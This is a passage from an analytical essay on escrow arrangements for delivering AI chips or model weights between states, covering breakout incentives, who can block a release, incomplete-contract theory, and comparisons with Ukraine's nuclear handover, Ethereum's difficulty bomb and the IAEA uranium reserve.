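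SIPRI cites a judgement that the cruise missiles on Ukraine's bombers had less sophisticated locks than the intercontinental missiles. Some tactical weapons may have had no electronic locks, and Sinovets thinks this uncertainty helps explain why Russia hurried to remove them. When Ukraine briefly stopped the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might "be destroyed at their current locations". A depositor could make the same threat about chips it could no longer control.

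Joint control didn't survive the dispute either. A document in the National Security Archive describes the weapons as under the operational control of a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. SIPRI reports that the argument over the weapons led to the abolition of the wider joint military command in June 1993. An international body that holds keys for an escrow could break up in the same way, so its founding treaty should specify who gets the keys if that happens.

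Possession still gave Ukraine something to bargain with. In January 1994, it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the missiles and bombers, and security assurances. The written assurances didn't specify what would happen if anyone broke them, and Russia broke them in 2014 and again in 2022. A beneficiary that seizes chips it cannot unlock may likewise hope to trade them for something else, and should ask how the depositor will be held to the new bargain.

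### When breaking out of an agreement pays

Seizure would probably end the wider agreement and restart the race for powerful AI. The model of two rivals in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which served earlier to compare a breach with an emergency stop, applies here too. In the paper's own notation, a state does better by staying if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

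Here U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the chance of catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break out wins. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0.

In the earlier example, breaking out pays if the chance of winning is above 74%. The next table gives this limit for other values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance | 60% chance |
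|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Never pays |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 63% |

A state that values victory at four times the agreement may therefore break out even if it expects to lose.

The paper also gives a level of danger above which breaking out never pays, whatever the chance of winning. It prints this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from the inequality. For a state that is certain to win, P(W|D) is 1, so staying is better only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1. The correct condition is

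P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

When winning is worth 1.5, the correct formula gives 33%, while the printed one gives 67%. The two agree only when U(W), the value of winning, is 2. Above 2, the printed formula makes agreements look safer than they are. If winning is worth 4, for example, it gives 25% instead of 75%. The error doesn't affect the 74% result, which comes directly from the inequality.

The paper acknowledges that its model is unrealistic in treating defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. If defeat is given an invented value of 0.3 instead of zero, the 74% limit falls to 68%, because a state that gambles and loses still keeps something. The model also treats breaking out as all or nothing, although a state could start by refusing one inspection.

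An escrow can make staying more attractive to the beneficiary. If breaking out would make it lose deposits it has yet to receive, worth R to it, the 1 on the right-hand side becomes 1 + R. With R at 0.2, the limit rises from 74% to 89%. But R shrinks with each release and reaches zero after the last one. R also doesn't restrain a beneficiary that can seize the deposit and open it.

### Why enforced rules can be less stable than inspections

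Aarne and Petrie think an agreement enforced by chips would probably be less stable than one that relies on inspections alone, provided that the inspections deal with the dangers that led to the agreement.

With inspections alone, every state still has unrestricted chips. If one is caught cheating, the others can drop their own limits at once, so the cheat gains little and P(W|D) stays fairly close to 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a state may secretly bypass the locks on its own chips. Its rivals then have to find a way to unlock theirs, which gives the cheat more time to get ahead. The cheat could also refuse to sign any rule change that would unlock its rivals' chips.

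On the other side, unlocking chips by hand would be slow, so a cheat might gain little before the others noticed, although a software flaw could unlock many chips at once. Enforced rules also prevent the sudden collapse that could follow when everybody has unrestricted chips ready to use. Inspections would fail if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking out, but Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid gain plausible in April 2025.

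An escrow is more lopsided than the agreements in their model, because only the beneficiary's chips need locks. If the beneficiary breaks out, the depositor can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, whereas the beneficiary would have to unlock its chips before responding to a breakout by the depositor. The terms could allow the beneficiary's chips to unlock as soon as the depositor broke the agreement, but a chip cannot detect such a breach, so somebody would have to certify it.

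## Finding who can still refuse: is discretion removed or moved?

Anyone whose work a release depends on can refuse to do it, including whoever has to certify a breach. To find out who can still refuse, a designer has to examine every step required between the signing of the agreement and the beneficiary's use of what it was promised. Descriptions of escrow schemes usually concentrate on the lock, which is only one of those steps.

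### An audit of every necessary act

The audit has three steps:

1. List every act the scheme needs, including routine ones that the agreement doesn't mention.
2. Name whoever performs each act, and anyone who could perform it instead.
3. Ask what happens if they do nothing.

The next table applies this to an escrow of model weights with a 4-of-7 key. The beneficiary will run the model on AI chips that need new firmware every three months.

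| Act | Who performs it | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Depositing a newer model about every ten months | The depositor | The beneficiary keeps the previous model, which loses value |
| Setup, including the test of the model and the division of the key | The depositor, the beneficiary and the key holders | The escrow never starts |
| Keeping the date | The key holders, who decide that the day has come | The file stays locked |
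| Supplying signatures or key shares | Any four of the seven key holders | The file stays locked |
| Updating the firmware | Whoever signs it | The chips lock within three months |
| Repairing and replacing chips | The chip maker | Fewer chips work each year |
| Supplying electricity | The beneficiary's power companies | The model stops until another supplier takes over |
| Keeping the running code up to date | The depositor's engineers | The weights open but may not run on newer chips |

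It takes four key holders to block this release. But if a single company signs the firmware, that company alone can make the release useless, and adding more key holders would not help. The blocking coalition for a whole scheme is the smallest group that can block at least one essential step.

Long lists are also fragile. If each of the eight acts independently has a 5% chance of failing (an invented figure), the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

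The audit has to include who can change the terms. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a chip's makers would configure who sets its rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The interval between compulsory updates would also be adjustable. If a refusal now takes three months to take effect, the signers could use their next update to shorten that to a week, and then refuse.

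Even a careful list will probably miss something. The parties could find the gaps with a practice release, in which they seal an old, harmless model for a month, then open it and try to run it.

### The argument that discretion only moves

A sceptic might say that an audit will always find somebody who can refuse:

1. Every lock needs upkeep until it opens, or can be replaced.
2. Whoever controls the upkeep or the replacement can refuse the release.
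3. So somebody can always refuse, and technical escrow only changes who that is.

Most designs still depend on people after the lock is set. Key holders have to keep their shares, someone has to keep a time-lock network running, and someone has to sign licences or firmware. Even when the rules on existing chips are permanent, the chips can be replaced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing new ones without the guarantee processor, though this would give the others time to react. The study suggests that states might spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make the chips alone.

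The hardest case for the sceptic is one in which the beneficiary already has the encrypted weights and a time-lock puzzle, and protected machines have confirmed that the puzzle's answer is the key to the weights.

This lock still needs upkeep, because a computer has to run for years without an undetected error. But the beneficiary does that work itself and can run copies of the calculation in several cities. It depends on others for electricity and processors, though it can buy these from many suppliers, so one supplier's refusal would not stop the release. The depositor cannot replace the lock, because it cannot reach the beneficiary's copies. Only the beneficiary can refuse the release, and it is the party waiting for it. Somebody still has discretion, as the sceptic says, but that discretion does not threaten the promise.

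An unlocked file is not yet a working model. The beneficiary also needs suitable chips and code, which the depositor or its government may be able to withhold. A scheme that delivers only a file may therefore leave them able to refuse. They can't refuse in this way if the beneficiary already has enough chips, spare parts and tested code.

A stronger reply is that each puzzle releases only one model. The beneficiary will need newer ones, and the depositor can refuse to deposit them. So a puzzle can remove the depositor's discretion over a single file, but not over whether to keep supplying good models. The sceptic is therefore right about most agreements that states would want to make, though not about every lock.

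### When it helps to move the power to refuse

The sceptic's conclusion also matters less than it seems to, because some powers to refuse are much harder to use than others.

An escrow may increase the number of people needed to refuse. Without one, the depositor can refuse alone. If it holds two of the seven seats in a 4-of-7 scheme, it has to persuade two other holders to refuse too.

It may cost more, as when the depositor forfeits a bond or has to stop a public time-lock network on which many others rely.

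A refusal may also show sooner. In the opening example, the leader gained 10 from the other states' five years of restraint before its only delivery was due. If it has to deliver every year and refuses the first time, the others can end their restraint after the leader has gained only 2.

Finally, the depositor may have to decide before its interests change, as when it signs five years of chip licences on the first day.

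Moving the power to refuse can also make things worse. The new holder may be a small supplier that nobody watches, or a state that wants something unrelated from the beneficiary. A government that openly breaks a promise damages its reputation somewhat, whereas a key holder can say it lost its share of the key by accident. The audit should therefore compare each power to refuse with what the depositor could have done without the escrow.

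### Who decides what the agreement left open

No agreement can provide for everything that might happen in five years. A new type of chip may not fit the agreed measure of computing power, or a firmware fix may slow every chip by 10%. Somebody then has to decide what the agreement requires.

Economists study this problem under the name of incomplete contracts. In 1986, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, which they called the residual right of control. This right matters because people invest less when someone else can later demand a share of the proceeds.

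Suppose a beneficiary has to spend 6 on a data centre before its chips unlock, and using the chips will then be worth 10. If a dispute arises that the agreement doesn't settle, and unlocking the chips requires one signer's consent, the signer can ask for payment once the data centre is built. If they split the 10 equally, the beneficiary gets only 5 after spending 6, so a beneficiary that expects this won't build the data centre.

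With a time-lock puzzle, residual control goes to the beneficiary, who alone can decide to stop the calculation if the sealed model turns out to be dangerous. With renewable chip licences, that control goes to the authoriser, even if the agreement describes the authoriser's job as purely technical.

Hart and John Moore extended the theory to larger groups in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). They divided the gains by the Shapley value, which imagines the parties joining in a random order and gives each the average of what it adds on joining. If any t of n signers can release the chips, the beneficiary adds the whole gain whenever at least t signers have joined before it. It is equally likely to find any number from 0 to n there already, so its share is

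(n − t + 1) / (n + 1).

The top of the fraction is the size of the blocking coalition. Applied to the data centre, the formula gives these results:

| Signatures needed | Beneficiary's share of 10 | Does it spend 6 on a data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| The only signer's | 5.0 | No |
| Both of two | 3.3 | No |
| Either of two | 6.7 | Yes |
| Any three of seven | 6.3 | Yes |
| Any four of seven | 5.0 | No |

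A second signer helps the beneficiary if it can replace the first, and hurts if both have to agree. A 4-of-7 scheme is no better here than a single signer, because every signer wants to be paid. It was far more reliable in the earlier calculations because they assumed that each holder fails or refuses independently, with a small probability. Holders with a fixed duty and no authority to negotiate should behave more like the holders in those calculations, which is a reason to forbid them from accepting anything in return for a share or a signature.

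The example leaves out the depositor's loss from a release. In addition, the theory was developed for firms, whose property rights courts will enforce, but between states, physical possession may matter more than ownership.

Some people may want to preserve a power to refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions the argument that a group able to hold up everybody's updates could use that power to insist on a fairer distribution of benefits or on greater safety. It also considers letting each major state veto AI development, because everyone bears the risks. Research chips would need signatures from all of these states, while chips that serve existing users would follow simpler rules that could not lock the chips. In an escrow, a beneficiary with such a veto could respond to a refused release by refusing to sign updates for the depositor's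 research chips, but only if those chips have locks too.

### A deadline in code that its users kept moving

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record of payments and programs kept by many independently run computers that follow the same rules. At first it relied on miners, who competed to add each block of transactions by doing large amounts of computation. Its developers planned to replace mining with a system called proof of stake, and they wanted to make sure the change would happen.

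In August 2015, *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (Tual, 2015) announced a device for this purpose, later known as the difficulty bomb. From block 200,000, it would make mining exponentially harder. Nobody would notice for about a year, after which blocks would start to slow down. Three or four months later, the network would reach an "Ice Age" in which nobody could find a block. According to Tual, this guaranteed a hard fork (a change of rules that older software cannot follow) within 16 months, or by about December 2016.

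The freeze happens if nobody acts, so it looks like a lock that opens by itself, but anyone who ran the software could replace that software. Tual came close to admitting this in the announcement, writing of another setting in the same update that miners could agree among themselves to change the code and that the developers "merely act as advisers to the community".

Beiko, Hancock and Rush (2021), in *EIP-4345*, show how a postponement worked. The part of the bomb that grows is

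2^(⌊(b − d) / 100,000⌋ − 2),

where b is the number of the current block, d is the postponement in blocks, and the brackets mean rounding down. It doubles every 100,000 blocks, or about every 15 days at the speed they assumed. Their proposal set d at 10.7 million. The software would then use what they call a "fake block number", as if the chain were about four and a half years younger than it was. They were aiming for a switch to proof of stake before June 2022, and noted that if it wasn't ready by then, the bomb could be delayed further.

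Ethereum wasn't ready to switch. *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement* (Beiko, 2022) lists five earlier upgrades that had postponed the difficulty bomb and gives notice of a sixth, due on 29 June 2022. The sixth delayed the bomb by another 700,000 blocks, or roughly 100 days, which made the growing part of the difficulty 128 times smaller. The original proposal was for 500,000 blocks, but the developers chose the larger number because there was "rough consensus" that mid-September felt right for the switch (*Delaying Difficulty Bomb to mid August 2022*). Ethereum did switch that September, nearly six years after the date in Tual's announcement.

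The bomb failed to guarantee a date. It guaranteed only that the rules would have to change, and the community met that requirement by changing the bomb. A forum comment in *EIP-5133* suggests why. Its writer complained that slower blocks raised costs for loyal users, and wanted any future postponement to come quickly. The bomb's full effect would have harmed everyone who could stop it, so they stopped it. A government that has promised not to build levees is in much the same position once people have built houses on the flood plain.

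Because of the bomb, however, the developers could not put off the switch by saying nothing. Each delay needed new software, a public announcement with a block number, and the cooperation of the people who ran the network's computers.

The designer of a chip schedule should ask who can give the chip a fake date. If the firmware signers can force an update on the chips, they can postpone an increase in computing power as easily as Ethereum's developers postponed the difficulty bomb. If the beneficiary can decline updates, the schedule is harder to postpone than Ethereum's was. According to Beiko, an Ethereum operator who ignored the upgrade would be stuck on a chain incompatible with the upgraded network, but a beneficiary that ignores an update can keep using its chips on its own, as long as they don't need the update to run.

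### A fuel reserve with an official at the door

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) controls its uranium reserve through written conditions and an official who applies them. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of nuclear fuel, stored in eastern Kazakhstan. That is typically enough to fill the core of one large reactor (Jawerth, *Fully Stocked and Operational*). The reserve is meant for countries that cannot get fuel any other way, so it secures much the same promise as an escrow.

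IAEA's *Use of LEU stored at the bank* gives the conditions for a release:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot obtain the fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest report on the country found that it had not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any issue about nuclear safeguards in the country.
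- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the fuel.

The country also has to pay the full cost of restocking the reserve. The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed.

Some of the conditions can be checked against records, but deciding what counts as "exceptional circumstances" takes judgement. The condition about open issues may also let the Board refuse a request without voting on it, since a government that opposed a release could try to raise a safeguards question in time.

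The conditions could have left more to judgement. In comments on an earlier draft, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed requiring that the agency's staff had found no sign of anything that "in its judgment" might be a proliferation concern. The published list has no such clause. NTI, which helped pay for the reserve, describes the Director General as a neutral third party but acknowledges that states the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may disagree.

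The Board approved the reserve long before anyone needed fuel from it. The vote in December 2010 was 28 in favour with six abstentions, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. A year earlier, the Board had approved a similar reserve in Russia, with eight votes against. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* reports that that resolution let the Director General conclude supply agreements without asking the Board each time. Governments on the Board therefore gave up a separate vote on any country they might later want to refuse.

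The agreement with the host country, which the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) reproduces, goes through the necessary acts much as an audit would:

| Act | What the host agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Keeping the uranium | It belongs to the IAEA, and nobody may search, requisition or confiscate it |
| Operating the store | Kazakhstan must always provide a licensed operator, and must see that the operator's duties are carried out if it closes |
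| Supplying electricity | Kazakhstan pays, and in a shortage must rank the IAEA's needs with those of its most important government institutions |
| Exporting the uranium | Export bans do not apply, but the IAEA must give 90 days' notice |
| Settling disputes | Three arbitrators decide, and the president of the International Court of Justice appoints any that are missing |
| Renewing the agreement | It continues for another ten years unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends |

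An escrow's host agreement could copy most of these terms. The agreement renews automatically unless someone objects, and the host cannot use a contractor's failure as an excuse.

Other parties can still delay a delivery. Jawerth reports that the IAEA needed transit agreements with China and Russia to move uranium to and from the site. The 60 cylinders must be recertified regularly before they can travel abroad. Donors' money should cover the running costs until 2036. The first shipment into the store took more than four weeks. If a delivery out took as long, and Kazakhstan insisted on its 90 days' notice, a country would wait about four months even if the Director General agreed at once.

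World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes a more basic doubt, which John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, raised when the Board approved the plan. He said nobody had explained how a country that was keeping its commitments could be denied fuel by other governments and then get it from the same governments through the IAEA. Buying the uranium in advance partly answers him, because the suppliers delivered it in 2019 and can no longer refuse to sell it. Governments still have some influence through the Board, the transit routes and the restocking.

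The reserve has not yet faced this test. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant that runs the store as saying that nobody had requested fuel since the reserve opened in December 2019. Ethereum's users had strong reasons to move their deadline, while no Director General has yet had to decide whether to release fuel to an unpopular country. So the two cases don't show that officials' promises are more reliable than commitments written in code.

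The more useful difference is what the promising side had already given up. Ethereum's developers and users kept control of the software throughout, whereas the uranium suppliers had transferred ownership of the material to the IAEA before any country asked for it. A depositor acts similarly to the suppliers when it hands over the encrypted weights, all the chips and the signed licences at the start.

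### Five designs compared

The table assumes a 4-of-7 key, a threshold clock that needs 13 of 23 nodes, a single authoriser for renewable chip licences, and licences signed in advance that are locked to the same clock. It also assumes that the chips do not need regular firmware updates. If they do, whoever signs the updates can, acting alone, block either chip design. The table covers only the time after setup and leaves out early release by the depositor, which can always hand over what it promised. Any agreed power to stop a release in an emergency would add to the delays.

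| Design | Blocking coalition | Releasing coalition | How visible a refusal is | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided key | Any four holders | Any four holders, with a copy of the encrypted file | Hidden until the release date unless the holders rehearse, and a holder can then claim an accident | No limit |
| Puzzle already in the beneficiary's hands | Only the beneficiary | Anyone with the file who solves the puzzle or factors its modulus | No one else is left to refuse, but a wrong key shows only at the end unless protected machines checked it | A machine 20 times slower takes 20 times as long |
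| Threshold clock | Any 11 nodes | Any 13 nodes, with a copy of the encrypted file | A missed round shows within seconds | Until the nodes sign, or permanent if they delete their key |
| Renewable chip licence | The authoriser | The authoriser, or the chip maker and the beneficiary together | Shows at the first missed renewal | Starts when stored licences run out, and has no limit |
| Chip licences signed in advance | Any 11 nodes, for batches still locked | Any 13 nodes with the beneficiary, or the chip maker and the beneficiary together | A missed round shows within seconds | As for the threshold clock, but batches already open keep running |
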